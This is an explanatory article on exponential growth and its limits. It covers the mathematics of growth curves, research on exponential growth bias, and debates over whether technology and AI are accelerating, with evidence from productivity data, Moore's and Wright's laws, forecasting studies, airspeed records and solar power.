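# Exponential growth in technology and in AI capability

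## What does it mean to say that something grows exponentially?

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every equal period, so it doubles at fixed intervals no matter how large it has become. Bacteria in a fresh culture grow this way, as does a debt at compound interest. Engineers and economists have long described technologies, especially computer chips, as growing exponentially, and many forecasters now describe artificial intelligence (AI) this way too. They point to charts of the computing power that developers use for AI models, the models' test scores, and the length of the tasks that the models can finish. Illustrations of the claim often show a person standing at the point where the curve turns upward.

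Elementary mathematics is enough to explain most of what it means for technology or AI to grow exponentially, but finding out whether they do requires data.

### Four shapes of growth

The textbook *Common Sense Mathematics* contrasts linear growth, which adds the same amount in every period (constant absolute change), with exponential growth, which adds the same percentage (constant relative change). If someone starts with 1,000 dollars and adds 80 dollars a year, they have 1,800 dollars after ten years and 5,000 after fifty. At 8% compound interest, the same 1,000 dollars grows to 2,159 dollars after ten years and about 46,900 after fifty.

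Linear growth is y = a + bt, where a is the starting value, t is time and b is the amount added per unit of time. Exponential growth is y = a × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. Textbooks often write the same curve as y = a × e^(rt), where e is about 2.718 and r is about 0.693/d.

Few real things can keep doubling forever. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) gives the example of a virus, whose exponential spread may end once it has infected much of the population and few potential hosts remain. The usual formula for this kind of growth is the logistic curve, or S-curve: y = K / (1 + (K/a − 1) × 2^(−t/d)), where K is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exponential. As y rises, the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left, and at half the ceiling it is half what it would have been with no ceiling. This halfway mark is the inflection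 point, where the curve stops getting steeper.

Hyperbolic growth eventually outpaces exponential growth. Its formula is y = a × T / (T − t), where T is a fixed future date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y approaches infinity as t approaches T. Some researchers have fitted curves of this family to the long history of the world economy.

The table shows one example of each shape, all starting from 1. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at time 10.

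| Time t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: 2^t | Logistic: 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | Hyperbolic: 10 / (10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 83.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 | no finite value |

At time 2 the logistic value is within 3% of the exponential one, so the two would be hard to tell apart with slightly noisy measurements. The hyperbolic curve stays low for most of its course and catches up with the straight line only at time 9. It overtakes the exponential in the last hundredth of a time unit before it becomes infinite.

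On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, linear growth is a straight line, exponential growth is a curve that keeps getting steeper, and logistic growth is a stretched S. The hyperbolic curve also steepens, approaching vertical as t approaches T. On a logarithmic axis, each mark is the same multiple of the mark below it, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. Exponential growth is a straight line on this axis, because taking logarithms of its formula gives log y = log a + t × (log 2)/d. The shorter the doubling time d, the steeper the line. Linear growth flattens as it rises, the logistic curve starts out straight and then levels off, and only the hyperbolic curve still bends upward.

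A curve can steepen on an ordinary axis without being exponential. Teichman and Zamir list the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, where each increase is larger than the last. But the ratio of each number to the one before it falls, from 4 to 2.25 to 1.78 to 1.56, whereas in an exponential series that ratio is constant. The squares therefore flatten out on a logarithmic axis.

### Doubling times and yearly factors

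A quantity that doubles every m months grows by a factor of 2^(12/m) each year. Modest differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the quantity within a few years.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times |
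| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 1,000 times |

When growth is slow, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage increase gives roughly the doubling time in years. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and its growth is still exponential, like the examples in the table.

### Why an exponential has no bend

On an ordinary axis, the chart's vertical scale determines where an exponential seems to bend from flat to steep. If y = a × 2^(t/d), then moving forward by a time s gives a × 2^((t+s)/d), which is the old value times 2^(s/d). That multiplier is the same at every point on the curve, so shifting an exponential in time is equivalent to multiplying all its values by a constant, which is also what rescaling the vertical axis does.

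The web article *why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* illustrates this with a quantity that grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, charted twenty years at a time. A turning point seems to appear in the chart for 1920 to 1940, in the one for 2000 to 2020, and in the others up to 2100. The curves are identical, and only the numbers on the vertical axis change, increasing by a factor of about 3,300 from each chart to the next.

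Suppose a viewer sees the bend where the drawn curve rises at 45 degrees. On a square chart that spans ten doublings, this point is 2.8 doublings before the right-hand edge, whatever the date at that edge. If someone redraws the chart to start and end five doublings later, the apparent bend also moves five doublings later, and the value that used to be at the top of the chart is now at 3% of its height.

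The legend of the chessboard, which Teichman and Zamir retell, has the same property. The inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on to the sixty-fourth. The total is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains. Every square after the first holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. The fifth, for example, holds 16 grains, and the first four together hold 15. So a person at any point on an exponential can correctly say that the latest doubling added more than all the growth before it.

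The curve y = e^x has a point of sharpest curvature, at x of about −0.35, but its location depends on the units. Measuring the same growth in kilograms instead of grams moves the point about ten doublings later.

Some moments in exponential growth matter more than others because the growing quantity reaches a threshold. An epidemic that doubles every three days will fill the hospitals in some particular week, and that week is a turning point for the patients. It matters because the beds run out, while the epidemic keeps growing at the same rate as before. Anyone who says that a technology is about to become important in this way needs evidence about the threshold.

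A real bend in exponential growth is a change in the growth rate, and therefore in the doubling time. If a quantity has doubled every seven months and begins to double every four, its yearly growth factor rises from 3.3 to 8, and its line on a logarithmic axis becomes 1.75 times as steep. Changing the units or the end date cannot produce such a bend. It is easy to miss on an ordinary axis because the curve was already getting steeper. Logistic growth never bends upward in this sense, since its growth rate falls from the start. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises continuously, and the date T at which the quantity would become infinite stays the same under any rescaling.

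### The everyday word and the technical one

In ordinary speech, "exponential" means fast, or faster than anyone expected. The University of Houston radio script *Exponential Growth* describes someone at George Mason University who reported about 300 congratulatory phone calls after the basketball team's upset win and said that the number was "rising exponentially". If the number of calls had doubled every day, within three weeks the university would have been receiving more calls a day than there were people in the United States.

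The blog post *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006) makes two complaints about this usage. One is that exponential growth can be very slow. A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.0000001 in each period needs almost seven million periods to double. The other is that speakers often have only two data points, a small number before and a large one after, and almost any kind of function can be fitted to two points. Calling the growth quadratic, or even sinusoidal, would be just as accurate. Checking whether the ratios are equal takes at least three measurements, and in practice many more.

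The technical sense also requires a measurable quantity. "AI is growing exponentially" is neither true nor false until the speaker says which quantity is growing. The choice of quantity can determine whether the claim is true, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly. Two people who measure the same progress on different scales can therefore both be right when one calls it exponential and the other calls it linear.

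### Exponential growth bias

People who extrapolate exponential growth by intuition usually guess far too low. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, and the classic experiment on it is Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's from 1975. According to Teichman and Zamir, participants saw an index of air pollution for the years 1970 to 1974, either as numbers (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) or as a graph. Some were asked to predict the index for 1979 without calculating, and others to say when it would reach a certain level. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer for 1979 is 22,026. Ninety percent of the participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

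Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summed up the errors in a formula. People extrapolate as if the growth were exponential but use only a fraction of the true exponent, typically about 0.20 when they see numbers and 0.04 when they see a graph. A fraction of 0.20 amounts to believing in a doubling time five times too long. For the pollution series it gives a forecast of about 400, and 0.04 gives about 180. (The formula has a second parameter, for a person's general willingness to name large numbers, which these two figures leave out.)

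The reason the error is so large is less certain. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people attend to the differences between successive numbers instead of the ratios. A follow-up with 128 psychology students, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), supports this explanation. The students saw the same rise from 3 to 148 in three, five or seven numbers. More numbers mean smaller differences between neighbours, so people who attend to differences should make lower forecasts. The students' forecasts were lower and less accurate with more numbers, and those based on seven were about a third as high as those based on three.

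Realism probably doesn't fully explain the low guesses, although no real pollution index multiplies by 150 in five years. The 1978 instructions told the students to assume that the process would go on uninhibited, and they still used less than a tenth of the exponent. Participants in a 2020 study of the COVID-19 pandemic, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, also underestimated growth, even though they were estimating case numbers for five days that had just passed rather than forecasting. Their average estimates lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

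The way growth is presented affects how accurately people estimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told one group that a disease was growing 26% a day and another that it was doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer to their question was about a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 in the group given the percentage and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time, still only about a quarter of the correct number. In an experiment with 122 participants, Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, got much more accurate estimates with logarithmic axes than with linear ones.

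Some writers use the bias to explain disagreements about AI. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, attributes people's repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". That may well be right about many of these people, but the laboratory results do not establish it. The experimenters built their series from the exponential formula and so knew the correct continuation, whereas nobody has the formula for a real technology. A person who expects an AI trend to slow down may be misjudging an exponential, or may think the trend is the early part of an S-curve, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

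## Is technology as a whole speeding up?

The idea that technology as a whole is speeding up is older than the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton of coal produced three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Ocean steamers seemed to confirm the rate. A steamer in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which Adams found accurate enough.

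A fixed doubling time of ten years is steady growth of about 7% a year. Adams's law of acceleration required slower doublings in earlier centuries, for which he had no statistics. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and, for simplicity, applied one uniform rate from 1800 back to 1400. He expected every American living in 2000 to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings after 1900 would have multiplied the world's power by about a thousand. World energy use rose roughly tenfold over the twentieth century, and better engines and power stations make up only a small part of the difference. Adams had qualified his forecast, writing that if the human mind grew like a vegetable, it must reach its limits.

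### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a general theory. It starts from feedback, in which people use the tools of one generation to make the next. In his model of computing, V is the computing power a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially.

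He then adds money. Better computers attract more spending, so spending N grows exponentially too, and knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N × V. The percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The solution he prints has only the square of time in the exponent, which is slower than that, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.)

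Progress with any single method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve because it eventually slows as the method nears its limits. Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. This argument rests on history, mainly that of computing, and on the expectation that engineers search harder for a replacement as a limit approaches. It doesn't follow from the feedback equations, which contain no limits for a new paradigm to overcome.

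From this Kurzweil concludes that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. The twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth. (A ten-year doubling alone gives about 15,000 years, but Kurzweil also expects the doubling time to shrink.) According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly forecast an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the "Singularity", a change too rapid for unaided people to follow, in 2045.

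Tim Urban's blog post *The AI Revolution* (2015) brought the theory to a much larger audience. His best-known drawing shows a figure standing on a graph of human progress over time, just before the line shoots upward. A second drawing hides everything to the figure's right, and the place looks ordinary. The bend in the line comes from the chart's scale, so the drawing is not evidence that progress is accelerating. Urban also imagines bringing a man from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill him. Urban calls that much change a "Die Progress Unit" and argues that the units have been getting shorter, since the man from 1750 would have to go back to a time before farming to find someone he could shock as badly.

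In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had started. He also wrote, correctly, that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is one smooth curve. Progress would have looked the same way in 1925, so this appearance isn't evidence that anything took off in 2025.

### The milestone chart

No instrument can measure "a year of progress at today's rate." Kurzweil can count calculations per second per dollar for computers, but for technology as a whole he counts milestones. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the chart that the argument depends on.

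The chart plots milestones in biological and technological history on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the next milestone, but only fourteen passed between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

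The slope means that the wait after each milestone is roughly a constant fraction of the time between that milestone and now. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected the underlying lists and merged them into 28 "canonical" milestones running from the Big Bang to the Internet. The version in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) places the wheel and writing 4,907 years ago, Greek democracy 2,437, the zero and the fall of Rome 1,440, and the printing press 539. On average, each milestone is about 45% as old as the one before it. Milestones spaced this way crowd together faster than exponential growth would require.

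The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends come from connecting arbitrarily chosen points. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that the more points he added to his graphs, the clearer the exponential trends became. But his examples were calculating machines, whose speed and price are recorded, and there is no comparable record for deciding whether democracy and the fall of Rome should each count as one milestone.

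Kurzweil gave a better answer in his 2005 book. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources that included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found that together they followed the same line. One person's taste can't explain that line if fifteen people chose their events independently and got the same result.

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied that the lists were less independent than they looked. One had reached him without dates, so he had supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses. A third came from a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's own average of thirteen of the others. Only Sagan's covered the whole span with its own dates. Most of the rest came from specialists, who each gave more weight to the period they studied.

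The twelve lists are reasonably independent and would be a fair amount of evidence if their compilers hadn't all looked back from about the same date. Modis raised this problem as an afterthought in 2012, after someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. Recent events seem more important, and the further back a list-maker looks, the fewer events stand out. Modis suggests that this alone could produce the whole pattern.

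Simple arithmetic supports him. If important events had always occurred at a constant rate, and an event twice as old was half as likely to make the list, the gaps between listed events would be proportional to their age. The chart would then show the same straight line even though nothing had sped up.

Adams recalled that before he turned six, in 1844, he had seen four impossibilities become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early form of photograph. Modis's table of 28 milestones includes none of them. It lists nothing between the industrial revolution, dated to about 1777, and the physics, radio, cars and aeroplanes of about 1900. A period that felt like a rush of inventions to someone living through it is therefore part of a 123-year gap in the table.

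Memory probably does not explain all of the apparent acceleration. Kurzweil is surely right that less changed in a thousand years of the Stone Age than in the last hundred, and estimates of population and output over the millennia support this. But we cannot tell from the chart how much events really crowd toward the present and how much we just remember recent ones better. This is especially true of the last few centuries, which matter most for a forecast.

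The chart also can't be used for a forecast, as Kurzweil himself insists. The journalist Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly added, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension invalid because a logarithmic time axis that counts back from the present cannot show the future. He wrote that the graphs are meant only to show that there has been acceleration. He also agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that its consequences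 are what become dramatic. The early Internet's growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 interested a few thousand scientists, while the same three doublings from 10 million transformed the world.

Modis made two forecasts from the milestones. If the change per milestone kept growing exponentially, the next milestones would fall in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 there would be one every six days. If it followed an S-curve, the next would come in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. The AI chatbots of 2022, if they count as a milestone, fall between the two forecasts for the next one, 27 years after the milestone that Modis dates to 1995. The weekly milestones have not appeared, but his error margin is twenty years or more, so the exponential forecast could still be right, though this becomes less likely each year.

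### Output per person

Economic statistics avoid the problem of choosing milestones. Statisticians add up everything that people buy and sell, using rules that don't depend on which inventions seem important. Kurzweil's book also lists the size of the economy among the things whose growth accelerates, so these statistics test one of his own claims.

The economist Charles Jones calculated in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) that output per person in the United States, the leading economy for more than a century, rose about seventeenfold after inflation between 1870 and 2014, or 2% a year on average. Productivity has two common measures, and the simpler is output per hour of work. The other, total factor productivity, is the growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of extra work, better-educated workers and more capital. It is the closest they come to measuring technology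 itself. The figures below for output per hour come from the economist Chad Syverson, and those for total factor productivity come from Robert Gordon's book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

| US measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1870–1929 | 1.8% |
| | 1929–2007 | 2.2% |
| | 2007–2024 | about 1.3% |
| Output per hour | 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| | 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
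| | 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| | 2005–2015 | 1.3% |
| Total factor productivity | 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
| | 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| | 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| | 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

Output per person has grown nearly exponentially for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years. Growth sped up modestly in the first half of the twentieth century, so a forecast made in 1929 by extending the trend since 1870 would have been about 30% too low for 2007. Since then the growth rate has fallen back. Electric power, cars, antibiotics, computers and the Internet all arrived during these 150 years, but none of them caused a lasting increase in the growth rate.

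Productivity growth slowed sharply in the early 1970s, recovered for about ten years as businesses adopted computers and the Internet, then slowed again. Output per hour grew at close to 2% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than in the previous decade but slower than in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth in output per person slowed less than productivity growth after 1973, mainly because a larger share of the population, especially women, took paid work.

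Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade can be converted into a growth rate comparable with these. When a total grows exponentially, the amount added each year doubles as often as the total does, so his claim implies a total that grows by about 7% a year and multiplies by about a thousand in a century. At 2% a year, the total would multiply by about seven.

Growth has also not sped up as society has spent more on invention, contrary to Kurzweil's model. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the effective number of researchers in the United States had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had stayed level or fallen. So far, it has taken more research just to keep growth steady. Each new idea may make the next one easier, as Kurzweil holds, but if so, something else has cancelled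 the effect.

Modis draws a stronger conclusion from the same economy, and it has not held up well. His forecasts show that it is no safer to assume growth must follow an S-curve than to assume it must be exponential. He fitted an S-curve to total US output, which matched the data about three times better than an exponential by a standard measure of error. On that basis he expected growth to decline steadily from 2013. Instead, total output grew by about 2.5% a year up to 2024, compared with less than 2% a year over the previous eleven years. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% of the population within about ten years. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

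### What the statistics leave out

People who think technology is accelerating can answer that output figures miss much of what technology does. To calculate real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index, so they have to judge how much of each price change reflects better quality. New products often enter the index years after they go on sale, and free services such as web search barely count toward output.

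In a 1996 study of lighting, the economist William Nordhaus worked out the price of a fixed amount of light from early lamps to modern bulbs. He found that conventional price indices, which follow the prices of lamps and fuel, had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of around a thousand since about 1800. If the same were true of many goods, living standards would have risen far more than official figures show.

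This objection is right about the level of growth, but acceleration depends on how growth changes over time. If measured growth is a steady 2% a year and statisticians miss another percentage point every year, true growth is a steady 3%. It would be accelerating only if the part they miss kept getting bigger. Gordon argues that this part was probably bigger in the past, because the official figures also failed to capture most of the benefit of electric light, running water and antibiotics. Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the statistics missed around half a percentage point of growth a year from 1983 to 2013 because of how they handle new products that replace old ones. The missed amount rose only slightly towards the end of that period.

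Free digital services might be an exception, but in every period output statistics leave out the value people get from inventions beyond what they pay for them. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up certain services for a year, and the median answer for search engines was about 17,500 dollars. Adding such amounts to national income would greatly raise the recent figures. Earlier figures would also rise if they included the value of older inventions, since few people would give up running water or antibiotics for a year for 17,500 dollars.

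Syverson (2017) tested whether unmeasured benefits of digital technology could explain the productivity slowdown. If productivity had kept growing after 2004 as fast as it did in the previous decade, the United States would have produced nearly $3 trillion more in 2015. The largest estimate he found of the unmeasured benefits was about a third of that. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown had little to do with how much information technology each country produced or used. If mismeasurement were the cause, the apparent slowdown should have been larger in countries with more digital technology.

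Averages can still hide rapid progress in some fields. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) discusses Urban's statement that the world changed more between 1985 and 2015 than in the thirty years before. He writes that this might be true of information technology and false of most other areas, such as energy and transport. Kurzweil conceded something similar in his reply to Lanier. He wrote that transport had leveled off at the top of its S-curve because communication now met many of the needs that travel once did, and that exponential growth applied specifically to the processing and movement of information. This is a much narrower law than the one in his essay of the same year, which covered all of technology.

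## Do single technologies improve exponentially, and for how long?

Some technologies outside information technology also improve exponentially. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles yearly cost records for 66 products, from computer memory to beer. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years. Polyester fibre became about 11% cheaper each year, solar panels about 10%, and American milk about 2%. When a cost falls by a steady percentage each year, the quantity a dollar buys grows exponentially. That quantity doubled about every 17 months for transistors and about every 35 years for milk.

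### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law was originally a prediction by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a computer chip would double about every two years. Researchers now also use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time: cost = B × e^(−mt). Here B is the starting cost, t is the time in years and m is the rate of decline, so m = 0.1 means a fall of about 10% a year.

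Wright's law dates from 1936, when the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes got cheaper by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. The formula is cost = B × x^(−w), where B is the cost of the first unit and x is the total number made so far. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, the product gets 20% cheaper. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing.

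Suppose a factory makes a product for 100 dollars a unit, and each doubling of the total number it has made cuts that cost by 20%. If the total doubles every two years, a unit costs 80 dollars after two years and 64 after four. Someone who knew only the dates and costs would find a steady decline of 10.6% a year and conclude that the product followed Moore's law.

The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law must fit the data equally well whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), then under Wright's law, cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = w × g.

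They diverge only when the growth rate of production changes. In the table, the factory stops expanding after the fourth year and keeps making about 1,170 units a year.

| Year | Total made so far | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | $80 | $80 |
| 4 | 4,000 | $64 | $64 |
| 10 | 11,000 | $46 | $33 |
| 20 | 22,700 | $37 | $11 |

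If Wright's law describes a real cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper by subsidising people to buy them, but if only time matters, the subsidy won't make costs fall any faster. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) mention this possibility in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, and they cite work by Christopher Magee and co-authors that counts against Wright's law. That work found that costs had fallen exponentially in some fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

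### How well the trends forecast

A curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so the useful test is a hindcast, which forecasts part of the past from earlier data alone. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. They treated one year in a record as the present, fitted each law to the data before it, and compared the forecast costs for later years with the actual costs. They repeated this for the other years, and in all analysed 37,745 forecast errors from five formulas.

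Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A sixth formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but gave such erratic forecasts that the team left it out of the comparison.

Sahal's argument implies this near tie. In almost every record, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured w was close to m/g. Lafond and colleagues got similar results with 51 products. For Wright's law, they also used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

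Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the number of years forecast ahead. A typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, and by factors of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. That is accurate enough to distinguish technologies whose costs fall quickly, such as transistors, from those whose costs fall slowly, such as milk production, but not to predict the year in which one technology will become cheaper than another.

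Farmer and Lafond explained why forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so one that raises the cost this year also raises the expected cost in every later year. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years ahead. The expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where the first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend.

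They tested this on 53 of their 66 technologies, forecasting up to twenty years ahead from only five yearly changes. With m = 5, the expression equals 1.2 at one year, 10 at five years, 30 at ten and 100 at twenty, so the typical error at twenty years is about nine times the error at one year. The two terms are equal at five years. Beyond that, when a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, most of the error comes from the estimated trend, which a few unusually good or bad years can skew.

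The actual errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this. They also found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the sixteen years they could test properly, which suggests that the underlying trends were fairly stable. There was some sign that progress was slower than forecast more than eleven years ahead.

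Even a long price record leaves a wide range of possible forecasts. A forecast based on 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels has a central estimate for 2030 of about 15 cents per watt of capacity, down from 82 cents in 2013. The 95% range is about 2 cents to $1.18, and there is about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for the next four years fell within its forecast range. The review also describes a study that compared expert forecasts with forecasts from both laws for six energy technologies. Every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

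### The missing failures

These data sets favour technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues used every record they could get that had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excluded products that failed sooner. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen by about 14% a year over a twenty-year record.

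They selected technologies that had improved, which was sensible because they wanted to study improvement. But they judged improvement over each whole record, including the years they then used to test their forecasts. They would probably have excluded a technology whose costs fell for ten years and then climbed back, and forecasts for it would have been among the worst. They checked that their results held when they removed half of the technologies at random, but this can't correct the problem because the remaining half had passed the same selection.

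The hindcasts are still good evidence that a technology that has been getting cheaper for years will usually keep getting cheaper for several more. They are much weaker evidence about how many new technologies will ever start such a trend, or how often a long trend ends.

### Airspeed

The rapid growth in the speed of piston-engined aircraft ended around 1939. Wilbur Wright flew at 61 km/h in October 1905, and by 1939 a German aeroplane had reached 755 km/h, so the record had doubled about every nine years. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and over the next fifty years the record for piston-engined aircraft rose only to about 850 km/h.

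Jets have no propeller to limit their speed. The jet speed record rose from 975 km/h in 1945 to 3,331 km/h in 1965, doubling about every eleven years. In July 1976 two American airmen flew an SR-71 Blackbird, a spy plane, at 3,530 km/h, only 6% faster than the 1965 record. Smithsonian Magazine still called it the fastest flight by a piloted jet forty years later, and according to 19FortyFive (2026), a defence news site, no crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has matched it since.

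From 1905 to 1976 the record doubled about every twelve years on average. Another fifty years at that rate would have brought it to about 62,000 km/h in 2026, well above the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about forecasting AI, describes the airspeed record as a series of three or four engine generations. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limit, then replaced it with a better one, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves.

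For such a series to add up to an exponential, each new ceiling must be about the same multiple of the last, and the new generations must arrive at regular intervals. If every ceiling is ten times as high as the one before and a new generation matures every ten years, the best available performance doubles about every three years. If each ceiling is higher only by the same amount, the series adds up to linear growth. Jets did replace propellers, as Kurzweil's argument would predict, but nothing guaranteed the right timing or the right size of step. (Some researchers have fitted a series of just two S-curves to AI progress.)

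The series ended in 1976 partly for economic reasons. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had already flown much faster in 1967, at about 7,270 km/h. But very fast aircraft need costly materials to withstand the heat of air friction, they burn a lot of fuel, and few customers wanted one. By the late 1980s officials were questioning the SR-71's running costs, and satellites could do much of its work. Airliners still cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s. The blog post likewise attributes the end of the series to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. A series of S-curves can therefore end either because engineers have no better method or because nobody will pay for one.

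### Solar power

Forecasters expected the growth of solar power to end too early. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra charted projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* against the solar capacity that the world added each year. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the editions repeatedly projected that yearly additions would level off or fall slightly, while real additions kept growing. The IEA calls its projections scenarios based on government policies, not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

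The growth was only roughly exponential, and a simple extrapolation could be just as wrong. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar energy's historical growth and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario for renewables, in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050.

Solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Its output had more than doubled in three years, and at that pace its share would pass 16% before 2030, about twenty years ahead of the scenario. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar's share of all energy was about 2%. Solar would have to grow about tenfold in two years to match the extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production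 was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential, and that they had no good error estimate for production.

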